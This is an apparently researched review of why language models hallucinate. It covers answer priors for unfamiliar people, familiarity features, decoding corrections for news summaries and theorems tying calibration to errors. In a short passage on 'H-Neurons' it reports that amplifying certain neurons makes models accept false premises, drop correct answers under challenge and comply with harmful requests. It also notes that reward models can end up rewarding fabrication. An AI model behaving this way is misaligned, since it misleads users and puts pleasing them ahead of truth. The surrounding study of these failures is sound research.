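The model's attention changes during the plateau even though the loss does not. When the model recalls a fact, attention heads in the first layer combine the parts of the person's name at its last token. Feed-forward blocks then look up facts about that person, and a later attention layer moves the relevant one to the position where the model predicts the value. Until that later layer works, the training signal from a wrong prediction is spread over irrelevant words and barely reaches the name, where the model needs to store the fact.

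To test this explanation, Zucchet's group saved a model's attention patterns at several stages of training, then trained new models from scratch, each using one set of saved patterns throughout. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 worked worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage, the model attended mainly to the words that identify the type of attribute, which are all it needs to predict the answer prior, and less to the name. Learning the answer prior therefore seems to delay learning about individuals.

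### What happens with strangers

The researchers also tested the model on 16,000 people who never appeared in training. Since names carry no information about attributes, the baseline is the lowest average loss any model could achieve on these people. Shortly after the plateau ended, the model's loss on them rose above the baseline. The model began giving high probabilities to wrong answers at about the same time as it began learning facts about the people in its training data.

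A simple case shows how the loss reveals overconfidence. Suppose a model gives one city a high probability and spreads the rest evenly over the other 799. If the stranger is equally likely to come from any of the 800, its average loss is:

| Probability of the favoured city | How often it is correct | Average loss (nats) | Excess over the answer prior (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125% | 0.125% | 6.7 | 0 |
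| 50% | 0.125% | 7.4 | 0.7 |
| 90% | 0.125% | 9.0 | 2.3 |

The model's hallucinations about strangers are therefore miscalibrated. A calibrated model would have kept giving each city a probability of 1 in 800, as this one did during the plateau.

The training data may explain why the model lost this ability. Predicting the answer prior lowers the loss only for people the model cannot identify. By the end of training few of those were left, so confident answers about unfamiliar names were no longer penalized. If this is right, models trained on web text should keep the fallback better, because new names keep appearing there. Zucchet's group found evidence against this explanation: adding people gradually during training made little difference to the overconfidence. However, the added people also kept reappearing, unlike many names on the web.

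Alternatively, the feed-forward blocks may work like a lookup table in which an unfamiliar name partly matches the names of people in the training data. Zucchet and colleagues leave open which of those people influence the answer about a stranger. If the model's answers are based on people with similar names, it will be overconfident about each stranger, but its answers across thousands of strangers could still match how common each answer is in the training data. Testing for a fallback on common answers therefore requires checking both the probabilities for each person and the overall share of each answer. These biographies can't settle the second point because all the cities are about equally common, but repeating the experiment with one city ten times as common as the others would settle it.

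The model was still less confident about people who were not in its training data than about people who were. Its top answer had a lower probability on average, and its predictions had higher entropy. So it had some information about whether a person was in that data, even though its probabilities for unseen people were badly wrong.

### Changing the default through fine-tuning

In 2024, Kang and colleagues found a more predictable fallback in versions of Llama 2 7B that they had fine-tuned. When given unfamiliar questions, the models defaulted to the answers paired with other unfamiliar questions in their fine-tuning data. Depending on that data, they split their answers evenly between B and C or gave "I don't know".

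Kang's group found the same effect in reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. The reward model learned to predict whether an answer was correct. Half of the training answers to familiar questions were correct, while those to unfamiliar questions were either all correct or all false. On new unfamiliar questions, the reward model's predictions moved toward the verdict it had seen for unfamiliar questions in training, regardless of whether the answer was correct. A reward model that defaults to "correct" would reward another model for making things up. They therefore trained reward models to avoid overestimating unfamiliar answers, which made biographies and plot summaries more accurate.

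These results may be compatible with those of Zucchet's group. Kang's models still had questions they could not answer during fine-tuning, so a shared default lowered their loss. In the invented biographies, few such cases remained by the end of training. The default should therefore weaken if fine-tuning continues until the model has memorized the unfamiliar answers.

Later studies have examined the effects of memorizing, but not whether it weakens the default. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a model's accuracy on known facts left out of fine-tuning peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned new facts. When the researchers fine-tuned only on facts the model already knew, accuracy stayed stable.

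Zucchet's group saw a more severe version, in which fine-tuning on new people made performance on the original ones collapse within a few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new people. Attention patterns barely changed, and a small feed-forward network without attention behaved similarly, so fine-tuning probably damaged the stored facts.

Memorizing new facts may also make their answers more likely in general. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that the tokens of these answers become much more probable even in unrelated contexts. This is a kind of frequency effect, but it favors recently learned answers, which need not be common. Kang's experiment with half B and half C, which used a model from 2023, is still the more direct test of a learned default.

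### Default answers in models trained on web text

Real names, unlike the invented ones, give clues about a person. Someone with a Korean name is more likely than the average person to have been born in Korea, so the best guess about a stranger uses both the type of question and the name. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) tried to separate such guesses from recall in GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. They gave the models sentences about invented people and counted an answer as confident if it was among the top three predictions for at least five paraphrases.

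Researchers found that models gave thousands of confident answers about people who don't exist. Models based some of these answers on the name. Others came from the wording alone, as when a model completes "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" because "was born in" and "London" often occur together in its training text. A model would give this second kind of answer if it ignored the name and relied on the answer prior.

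Even correct answers are often weak evidence of recall. The researchers examined 1,209 statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that earlier studies had treated as known facts. They judged that the model probably relied on clues such as the subject's name in 510 of them, and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for it to have memorized.

Recall depended on feed-forward blocks in the middle layers, while guesses depended more on late feed-forward blocks at the last token. The researchers found this by disrupting the model's representation of the subject, then restoring one position and layer at a time to see which brought the prediction back. Token frequency neurons are in the last layer's feed-forward block, so they could contribute to guesses, but this study did not measure frequency effects. It also excluded completions such as "the" and "a" from the factual categories, so it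 can't show how often a model falls back on the unigram distribution instead of naming a plausible place.

The answers that models give most often are not always the most frequent words. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared the answers of 105 models in 96 categories. The models agreed closely, with "Sahara", "quartz" and "Zeus" each making up at least 96% of the answers in their categories. But in only 14 categories, the most common answer was also the one with the highest word frequency. Within categories, the rank correlation between a word's frequency and how often models gave it as an answer averaged just 0.30.

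This counts against a default based on word frequency alone, but much less against an answer prior, which can differ from word frequency even among valid answers. These questions also have many equally correct answers, so the results show what models prefer when they can choose freely. Models may guess differently when they are missing a fact.

### Detecting an unfamiliar name

A model has to distinguish people it knows from people it doesn't in order to use an answer prior only when needed. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a signal of this distinction in Google's Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model gave at least two correct facts about it, counted it as unknown if every answer was wrong, and discarded the rest.

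Some features found with sparse autoencoders were active almost only on known items, and others almost only on unknown ones. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the altered names "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The features that best separated known from unknown items were in the middle layers.

The group then added the "unknown" feature's direction to the residual stream of the Gemma 2 2B chat model at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's question. The model refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown items. Adding the "known" feature slightly reduced refusals, and in one example it led the model to invent facts about a non-existent player. When the researchers changed the weights so that no component could write to the residual stream in the "unknown" direction, refusals fell sharply.

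The "unknown" feature also reduced later heads' attention to the name, even for famous names. Some of these heads normally extract facts about a person, as the last step of the recall circuit does in Zucchet's models. A signal of unfamiliarity could therefore block recall and leave the model to refuse or guess. That would explain when a model falls back on an answer prior, but Ferrando's group measured refusals and attention and did not compare the wrong answers with answer frequencies.

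The steering was strong, adding a vector about twice as long as the residual stream. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tested whether the feature has the same effect at values that occur naturally. It reproduced the original result on 400 questions about unknown items, where strong steering raised the refusal rate from 33% to 79%. Setting the feature to a high but natural value raised the refusal rate by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance.

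Copying the feature's value from a question about an unknown item to a paired question about a known one reproduced only 12% of the difference in refusals between the two, an effect again too small to distinguish from zero. Setting a separate direction, linked to refusing instructions, to a natural value raised such refusals by 29 points, so the method can detect an effect when there is one.

Familiarity may still matter, but a single feature seems to capture little of it. In Llama 3.1 8B, Che and Li used the average difference between known and unknown items as a direction. Copying values along this direction reproduced 89% of the difference in refusals, but removing the signal eliminated only 7%, possibly because other parts of the model carry the same information. In Gemma, copying reproduced 27% and removal eliminated 61%. The models thus have information about familiarity that can change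 their answers, but it is unclear how they normally use it.

### Guessing or refusing

A model can detect that a name is unfamiliar without acting on that information. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) found that simple classifiers could reliably tell from a model's activations whether it knew an entity. But the models still strongly preferred specific sentence completions to vaguer, safer ones, whether or not they knew the entity.

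*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) describes two groups of models that responded differently to questions about little-known people. One group often answered "unknown", while the other never did and always produced a confident-looking biography.

The instructions matter at least as much. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four chat models 3,000 questions about invented people, companies, buildings and other subjects. The right response was always to decline. The share of questions that got a made-up answer, averaged over 15 types of question, depended heavily on the instructions:

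| Model | "Answer with a single short phrase" | No instruction | Told to say "I don't know" if unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 63.5% | 37.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.0% | 26.7% | 3.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87.1% | 27.2% | 0% |

The models had no more information in one column than in another, so a lack of knowledge alone cannot explain how often they made up an answer. Token frequency may still have affected which answer they gave. For example, a model answered "United States" when asked which country the non-existent Tedoso Hall is in.

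Lu's group proposes another reason models answer some types of question and decline others. For some relations, such as that between a landmark and its country, multiplying the model's representation of the subject by a fixed matrix and adding a fixed vector can approximate its representation of the answer. The better this worked for a relation, the more often the models made up answers, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84. The researchers suggest that this conversion produces a plausible answer even when the subject doesn't exist.

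The answer prior could explain much of this pattern. If a relation has only a few common answers, their average representation is already close to many correct ones, so the constant vector alone can score well. Lu and colleagues tested for this using the effective number of answers, the number of equally likely answers that would have the same entropy. For example, a split of three quarters Paris and one quarter Lima counts as about 1.75 answers. This number and the choice of model together accounted for 61% of the variation in made-up answers. Adding their linearity score raised this to 65%, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Adding the score to five other sets of controls did produce significant improvements, so the data do not clearly favour either explanation.

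### Repetition and invention

Some models invent an answer instead of giving a common one or refusing. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked models to continue lists such as "The following 25 manga were drawn by Haru Tanemura", where the artist is made up. About 15% of the answers from Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters were new inventions. For larger Pythia models, it was over 30%, and they repeated earlier items less often. None of the Pythia models declined to answer.

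The same shift occurred during training. When asked to list 25 answers to questions that had at most 15 correct ones, Pythia 6.9B mostly repeated itself after training on 2 to 4 billion tokens. With more training, it gave both more correct answers and more invented ones. Within a single long list, models tended to move in the opposite direction, from correct answers to invented ones and then to repetition. Instruction-tuned models generally invented more and repeated less than their base versions. Llama 3 70B was an exception and more often stopped early or changed the subject.

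Ivgi's group interprets repetition as the simplest fallback, since an item already in the list is at least plausible there. If so, the model is falling back on the context, and induction heads provide a mechanism for this. But repetition can also come from an answer prior. The researchers always picked the most probable token, so a model with the same answer prior at each position in the list would write the most common answer 25 times. Sampling from that prior would instead give a varied list of wrong answers, and the researchers did find that with sampling, models repeated less and invented more.

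One could tell these explanations apart by checking which answers the models repeat. If they fall back on an answer prior, the repeated items should be common answers to that type of question. If they copy from the context, they should be about as likely to repeat a rare answer as a common one once it has appeared. The list format also pushes models to continue, so the lists are better evidence of what a model writes when it has to answer than of how often it would answer if it didn't have to.

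### Neurons that predict false answers

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for individual neurons involved in giving false answers. They asked six models trivia questions, repeating each question ten times, and for each model kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong. They then trained a classifier to predict false answers from the neurons' contributions, with a penalty that made it use as few neurons as possible. It selected less than 0.1% of the neurons.

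On new trivia questions, the classifiers were right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers that used randomly chosen neurons. On questions about things that don't exist, accuracy ranged from 72% to 97% in five of the models. In Llama 3.1 8B it was 43%, lower than the 51% for random neurons. The classifiers also worked on the base versions of the models, so the signal was present before the models were trained as assistants.

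Turning these neurons up made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, abandon a correct answer when challenged and comply with harmful requests. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for even when that means being untruthful. In some models, however, compliance fell at intermediate settings.

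Later tests support only part of this. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, repeated the search in six subject areas, including law, finance and science. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers averaged 0.78 in the area they were trained on but only 0.56 in other areas. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) confirmed that such neurons predict false answers and that suppressing them changes accuracy. However, the selected neurons seem to be a sample from larger groups that behave alike, so the model holds this information in other neurons too.

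Over-compliance could explain why a model answers at all, and the answer prior could explain which answer it gives. The selection of questions does not separate confident errors from calibrated guesses. A model that guessed birthplaces evenly from 800 cities would be wrong all ten times for 99% of people, even though its probabilities were correct. Gao's group did not test whether the neurons favour common answers. Amplifying these neurons while asking about invented people could show whether the models only answer more often or also shift toward common answers.

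## News summaries that drift to common text when the model is unsure

Models that summarize news articles have the facts in their input, but they still add details that the articles don't support. In *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022) proposed that this happens because an uncertain model defaults to text that was common in its training data, whatever the article contains. They measured uncertainty at the points where unsupported text begins, then changed how the model chooses tokens when uncertainty is high. Their results link unsupported text to uncertainty, but are much weaker evidence that defaulting to common text is the cause.

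### Labels on journalists' summaries

The experiments use XSUM, a set of 226,711 BBC articles, each paired with a one-sentence summary. The group tested BART, which was pretrained on other text before being trained on XSUM, and a transformer trained only on XSUM.

The labels for unsupported text came from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020). Three annotators compared each summary with its article and marked every span that the article did not support. The summaries covered 500 articles and were written by four models and the original journalists. The annotators found unsupported text in 76.9% of the journalists' summaries, compared with 73% to 79% for the models. An XSUM summary is the article's opening sentence, so it often contains facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. For example, one summary mentions the 2016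 London mayoral election, but its article never gives the year.

Van der Poel and colleagues used the labels on the journalists' summaries and measured the entropy of each model's prediction at every token in them. A "hallucinated" token in this experiment is therefore usually a true detail that a journalist added, not something the model made up.

| Token in the journalist's summary | Average entropy, XSUM-only transformer | Average entropy, BART |
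|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 3.69 | 2.39 |
| First token of an unsupported span | 4.20 | 3.11 |
| Later tokens of an unsupported span | 3.74 | 2.45 |

(The last row comes from an appendix that appears to swap the two models' columns. The values above follow the order in the main text.)

Entropy is higher where an unsupported span begins, by at least seven standard errors in both models, and then falls almost to its usual level. But a model can't easily predict a fact that is missing from the article, so entropy should rise there even if the model never falls back on common text. Unsupported spans may also be more likely than other text to start with a name, date or number, which is hard to predict even when the article contains it. A fairer test would compare the first tokens of unsupported spans with the first tokens of supported names and numbers.

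The labels add another complication because the annotators often marked an entire model-written summary as hallucinated when it missed the article's meaning, according to *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021). If they did the same with some of the journalists' summaries, the "first hallucinated token" in those summaries was just the first word, which is always hard to predict. The experiment also didn't measure how common the models' preferred tokens were at these points, so it didn't test the central claim about frequency.

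### Subtracting what is likely without the article

The correction adapts a 2016 method by Li and colleagues for chatbots that gave generic replies. It uses pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more likely the article makes a token:

log p(y | article, preceding words) − log p(y | preceding words)

The second probability comes from a separate language model that is not given the article being summarized. Van der Poel and colleagues trained it on XSUM articles as well as summaries because the summaries alone did not contain enough text.

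The group modified beam search to give a candidate token y this score whenever the entropy H of the summarizer's prediction is at least a threshold τ:

score(y) = log p(y | article, preceding words) − λ log p(y | preceding words)

Below the threshold τ, the score is just the first term, as in ordinary beam search. The weight λ sets how strong the correction is. For the XSUM-only transformer, the group chose λ = 0.13 and τ = 3.56.

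As an invented example, suppose an article reports that a tractor hit a man, and the summary so far is "A man has died after being hit by a". The entropy is 4, so the correction applies. Using natural logarithms:

| | "car" | "tractor" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with the article | 20% | 12% |
| Probability without the article | 40% | 0.5% |
| Log probability with the article | −1.61 | −2.12 |
| 0.13 × log probability without it | −0.12 | −0.69 |
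| Score | −1.49 | −1.43 |

"Car" wins on probability, but "tractor" wins after the subtraction. With λ = 0.066, about the weight used for BART, "car" would still win, by −1.55 to −1.77. (The 2022 appendix prints BART's weight as 0.656, but a later study that reused the setting gives it as 0.0656.)

A much larger weight can favor unlikely tokens. With λ = 1, "tractor" scores 3.2, but a stray token scores 6.9 if its probability is 0.1% with the article and one in a million without it. The usual safeguard, described in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a survey of 116 works, is to consider only tokens that are already plausible under the main model.

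### Effects on tokens and summaries

The correction lowered the probability of supported tokens as well as unsupported ones. In the XSUM-only transformer, the average log probability fell by 0.55 for the first token of an unsupported span and by 0.35 for supported tokens, equivalent to cutting their probabilities by 42% and 30%. In BART, it fell by only 0.13 and 0.07, and it fell no more for later tokens in unsupported spans than for supported tokens.

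The formula as printed can't produce these falls. It subtracts a log probability, which is never positive, so it can only raise a token's score. The scores could fall if the group rescaled the corrected probabilities to add up to 1, but the paper doesn't describe that step.

The threshold is also less selective than it seems. It is 3.56, below the XSUM-only transformer's average entropy of 3.69 on supported tokens, so the correction probably applies to many of them. The group chose λ and τ partly to lower the scores of the first unsupported tokens in the same 500 summaries they used to report the effect. A separate labelled set would have given a fairer estimate.

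Summary quality hardly changed as measured by ROUGE-L, the overlap with the journalist's summary, which went from 0.252 to 0.249 in the XSUM-only transformer and stayed at 0.372 in BART. Two automated factuality checks gave conflicting results. The first rose from 0.155 to 0.167 in the XSUM-only transformer and from 0.126 to 0.128 in BART, while the second fell from 0.221 to 0.193 in the XSUM-only transformer and from 0.232 to 0.227 in BART. Van der Poel and colleagues trust the first more because its underlying model was trained for XSUM, but they had no human ratings to show which check was more accurate.

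In one example from the paper, the correction improved one model's summary but introduced an error into another's. The article is about a driver who had been drinking and killed a motorcyclist. With the correction, BART wrote "drink-driver" instead of "man", which is more specific and supported by the article. The transformer trained only on XSUM, however, now described a crash that "killed a couple".

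### A baseline for the topic

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information* that the baseline should depend on the article's topic. In one of their examples, an economist expects Scottish businesses to have a successful 2017, but the 2022 method produced a summary in which the Scottish Chambers of Commerce "issued a warning". Warnings are common in economic news, so a baseline conditioned on the topic gives "warning" a higher probability, and the correction penalizes it more. This baseline is closer to an answer prior because it reflects what is common in texts of this kind.

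Their method extracts three keywords from the article, such as "economy", "businesses" and "GDP", and adds them, along with the phrase "that is to say", to the input of both models. They tested it on 11,333 XSUM articles with two pretrained summarizers, BART and PEGASUS. AlignScore is an automated measure of whether the article supports the summary.

| Method | AlignScore, BART | ROUGE-L, BART | AlignScore, PEGASUS | ROUGE-L, PEGASUS |
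|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 60.02 | 35.90 | 59.28 | 38.02 |
| 2022 correction | 60.09 | 35.90 | 59.31 | 38.01 |
| Topic baseline | 60.78 | 35.81 | 59.40 | 38.06 |

The 2022 correction made almost no difference. In BART, the topic baseline did better than the 2022 correction by a statistically significant margin, but the gain was still under one point. AlignScore also varied with the wording of the prompt, from 60.33 to 60.78 across 19 versions, and the reported result uses the best one.

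The gain may not come from the subtraction alone, because the summarizer also receives the keywords. Replacing the keywords with random words still gave a score of 60.47, which kept more than half of the improvement over the 2022 correction. Giving the summarizer the keywords without subtracting anything would separate the two effects. The entropy threshold contributed little. Applying the corrections at every step gave almost the same scores as using the threshold (60.57 for the topic correction and 60.06 for the original).

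Chae and colleagues also checked 500 summaries made with their method and found errors in 46%. The keywords missed the topic in 24% of the summaries, the model got names or numbers wrong in 11%, and it hallucinated for other reasons in another 11%.

### Later methods and newer models

Most later methods use a single model for both predictions and apply the correction at every step. Context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Trusting Your Evidence*, runs the model with and without the article and combines the logits:

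(1 + α) × logit with the article − α × logit without it

Setting α = 0.5 ranks the candidates in the same order as λ = 1/3 in the 2022 formula, a much stronger correction than those used in the 2022 work. On XSUM, this correction raised LLaMA 30B's score on FactKB, an automated factuality check, from 47.7 to 66.4, and its ROUGE-L from 18.7 to 22.0.

This subtraction does not help every newer model. When Tao and Agrawal (2026) tested it on dialogue summaries in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, AlignScore rose from 74.8 to 77.4 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 78.8 to 81.0 for the 70B version, but fell from 68.9 to 64.6 for Ministral 3 8B. Their own method chooses between the predictions made with and without the context, and subtracts only when neither is a clear choice. On question answering, it subtracted for just 1% to 2% of tokens. Removing the subtraction changed accuracy by at most one point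 in a small test on Llama 3.1 8B, so most of the benefit came from choosing the right prediction.

The subtraction helps most when the text contradicts what the model has learned. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) tested six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families on questions about a passage. Context-aware decoding gained 7.8 points on passages with altered facts and lost 2.1 on ordinary ones. With two baselines, one with an instruction to ignore the passage and one with an unrelated passage, the gains were 7.2 points on altered passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones. This suggests that the choice of baseline matters as much as the strength of the correction.

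*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of controlling how models use context, including two decoders that take entropy into account. On the two more realistic datasets, average gains over ordinary decoding were close to zero. Techniques that made models follow relevant text more closely tended to make them worse at ignoring irrelevant text.

All of these methods aim for faithfulness to the source, which may itself be wrong. Huang points out that if a passage contains a wrong date, that date may be the token whose probability the passage raises most, so the correction favours it.

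### Is common text the cause?

The baseline in these methods is a language model that does not see the article, rather than the unigram distribution. This model gives "Commerce" a high probability after "the Scottish Chambers of", although the word is rare overall, and gives "the" almost none after "hit by a". Subtracting the baseline therefore penalizes text that is predictable from the preceding words, whether or not its tokens are frequent. Scaling down the bias in GPT-2's final normalization comes closer to removing the effect of frequency itself. A direct test would subtract each token's log frequency at the same uncertain steps and compare the results with those of the 2022 baseline.

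The formula also has little effect where a fallback should be strongest. If the article contains nothing about the next token, a good summarizer's prediction should match the baseline, and the score becomes

log p − λ log p = (1 − λ) log p

For any λ below 1, this leaves the candidates in the same order. The correction can therefore help when the article contains the answer and the model gives it too little weight, but not when the fact is missing, as with the unknown people in the earlier experiments. In that case, no choice of detail will make the summary faithful, so the model needs to leave the detail out.

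A successful correction would show that reducing the baseline's influence prevents some errors, but not that the baseline causes most of them. Methods that subtract nothing can also improve faithfulness. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adds a fixed bonus to the logit of every token that appears in the source. On XSUM, this gave Llama 3 8B a FactKB score of 66.3, compared with 45.8 for context-aware decoding, though ROUGE-L was slightly lower (12.5 against 12.9). The bonus compensates for weak use of the source, regardless of what causes it.

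Research on image-description models gives a stronger reason for caution. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) examined methods that subtract a prediction made from a degraded image or a misleading prompt. The subtraction raised the scores of hallucinated objects as often as it lowered them, and random noise of similar size worked at least as well. Most of the improvement in captions came from the plausibility safeguard, which made the model choose the top token more often. The 2022 summarization method has no such safeguard, so that explanation doesn't apply to it, but comparing it with random noise would be just as useful.

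Entropy is also an imperfect trigger. *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured entropy at the steps where a model commits to an answer. In long captions, 71.6% of all steps had higher entropy than 90% of those commitment steps, so most of the text can set off a fixed threshold. A threshold also misses errors the model makes confidently, and *See Only When Needed* (2026) lists this as a failure of its own entropy trigger.

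The claim about common text needs evidence from the models' own mistakes. Researchers could collect the unsupported tokens that a summarizer writes, match each with a token the article would have supported, and compare how frequent the two are overall and how probable each is when the model isn't given the article. If the model falls back on frequent tokens, the unsupported token should usually be the more common one, and by a wider margin when entropy is high.

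## Calibrated hallucination: the theorem, its tests and today's assistants

Software could in principle check each detail of a summary against the source article and filter out the unsupported ones, but a model that answers from memory has no source to check against. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that this makes some errors unavoidable for a calibrated model. If facts follow no pattern, the model must produce falsehoods at least roughly as often as its training text states facts that appear there only once. The answer prior suggests which errors these will be.

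### Naming London

Suppose 20% of the people in the training text were born in London and 1% in each of 80 other cities. If a model knows nothing about a particular person, its best prediction is this answer prior. When it names London with 20% confidence, it is wrong about four such people in five but perfectly calibrated, because its confidence matches its accuracy.

The errors look different depending on how software picks the city:

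| | Always the most probable city | Sampling from the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that name London | 100% | 20% |
| Correct answers | 20% | 4.8% |
| Wrong answers that name London | 100% | 17% |

Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable answer, gives everyone the same birthplace. Sampling spreads the errors over all 81 cities and reproduces the real share of Londoners, but it gives a person's correct birthplace much less often.

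A model that gave this prediction for everyone, including people whose birthplace appears in thousands of documents, would be calibrated but useless, like one that always predicts the unigram distribution. Calibration alone doesn't show that a model's predictions are informative. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a weather forecaster who predicts the yearly average chance of rain every day.

### The theorem and its assumptions

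Kalai and Vempala consider arbitrary facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. A good predictor should assign a high probability to "sandwich" after "tuna", but if a model makes up a whole sentence about a stranger's lunch, the sentence is almost certainly false.

The simplest version of the theorem makes several assumptions:

- The training documents are independent samples from a fixed distribution. Each contains at most one such piece of information, and all of them are true.
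- Plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber facts.
- The training data give no clue about which unseen statements are true. All of them are equally likely to be facts, and they have the same expected frequency.
- The model writes freely, without a prompt.

Calibration here applies to statements, not tokens. When statements are grouped by the probability the model gives them, the model's total probability for each group must match that group's share of real text. Kalai and Vempala chose this definition partly because old trigram models, which predict each token from the two before it, are calibrated token by token but write mostly gibberish.

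For at least 99% of possible training sets, the theorem then gives

hallucination rate ≥ once-seen share − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. The once-seen share is the number of facts that appear in exactly one document, divided by n. Miscalibration runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much probability would have to move to make the model calibrated. If half of all statements about lunches appear once, and the last two terms are small, a calibrated model makes up about half of its statements about lunches.

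The result holds for any training algorithm, so it does not depend on transformers. It does not explain errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or in facts that the training text repeats. Kalai and Vempala note that most published articles are probably mentioned several times online, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Those errors need another explanation, perhaps that networks store titles less reliably than databases do.

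### Why facts seen once matter

The once-seen share estimates how much of a distribution a sample has missed, using a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a training set has ten statements, and four of them each contain a fact that appears in no other statement. If we remove one statement at random and treat it as new, there is a 40% chance that the other nine don't contain its fact. The method therefore estimates that about 40% of new statements will contain an unseen fact.

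The same argument works in symbols. If a fact has probability p, the chance that it appears exactly once in n statements is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing over all facts and dividing by n gives an expected once-seen share of

Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

which is exactly the probability that a new statement is missing from n − 1 earlier ones.

A model trained on text with a once-seen share of 40% never errs if it only repeats statements from its training data. But it then gives zero probability to statements that make up about 40% of real text, so its miscalibration is 40 points and the bound falls to zero. To be calibrated, it has to give at least about 40% of its probability to unseen statements, and it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones. If one in a thousand unseen statements is true, nearly all of that 40% goes to falsehoods.

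Miscalibration lowers the bound but not necessarily the number of errors. In the biography experiments, for example, models were overconfident about unfamiliar people and still almost always wrong.

### The 2025 bound and "I don't know"

The first theorem is of little use when a question has only a few hundred possible answers. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the third term alone subtracts 82 percentage points. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a version that works for such questions and allows for prompts and abstaining. With N training examples, it gives

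error rate ≥ once-seen share − 2 / (wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

again for at least 99% of cases. If 20% of the examples are birthdays seen only once, a calibrated model trained on 100 million examples must err on at least 18%. With a million examples, the guaranteed minimum is only about 8%. The paper's own summary, that a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts, leaves out these corrections. Kalai's group also proved that a calibrated model can keep its error rate close to the once-seen share, so the bound can't be much higher.

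The proof for this case builds on a more general result about telling valid answers from errors. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid answers drawn from real text and half are random wrong ones. A language model can take this test if one counts an answer as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of wrong answers. Then

error rate ≥ 2 × share of items misclassified − valid answers / wrong answers − miscalibration

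The factor of 2 has a separate explanation for each type of mistake:

1. If the model accepts a wrong answer, it gives that answer a probability at least twice as large as the answer's share of the test.
2. If it rejects valid answers, those answers make up twice as large a share of real text as of the test. A calibrated model gives everything below the threshold the same total probability as real text does. Valid answers can absorb very little of this because each is below the threshold, so most of it goes to wrong answers.

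For an unknown birthday, a calibrated model might give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, which makes up half the test. The lower bound on its error rate is therefore 2 × ½ − 1/364, or about 99.7%. A date sampled from the model is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also about 99.7%.

The formula with the once-seen share assumes that every answer is equally likely, which is roughly true of birthdays but not of birthplaces. With 81 equally common cities, a sampled guess about a stranger is wrong 98.8% of the time. In the London example, the error rate is 95.2% with sampling and 80% with greedy decoding. Greedy decoding also falls outside the theorem's definition of calibration, because it names London 100% of the time instead of 20%. An uneven answer prior can make errors less frequent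 than the theorem implies, and the remaining errors more alike.

"I don't know" counts as a valid answer in this version, but a calibrated model gives that answer only as often as it appears in comparable training text. If half of the answers about obscure people in that text were "I don't know", the model would abstain for half of such people and guess for the rest. Adding such replies to the training text would reduce errors but not eliminate them.

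A program could avoid hallucination by answering a fixed set of questions from a database and replying "I don't know" to everything else. It would not be calibrated, because real text contains answers to some of those other questions. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucination is inevitable for calibrated base models, but not for language models in general.

### Varying the once-seen facts

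Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by changing how often facts repeat. They took films from IMDb and wrote each as a list of actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They copied each film a random number of times, using a distribution that made a few films very common, and drew 10,000 entries as training data. Changing the shape of the distribution changed the share of films that appeared only once.

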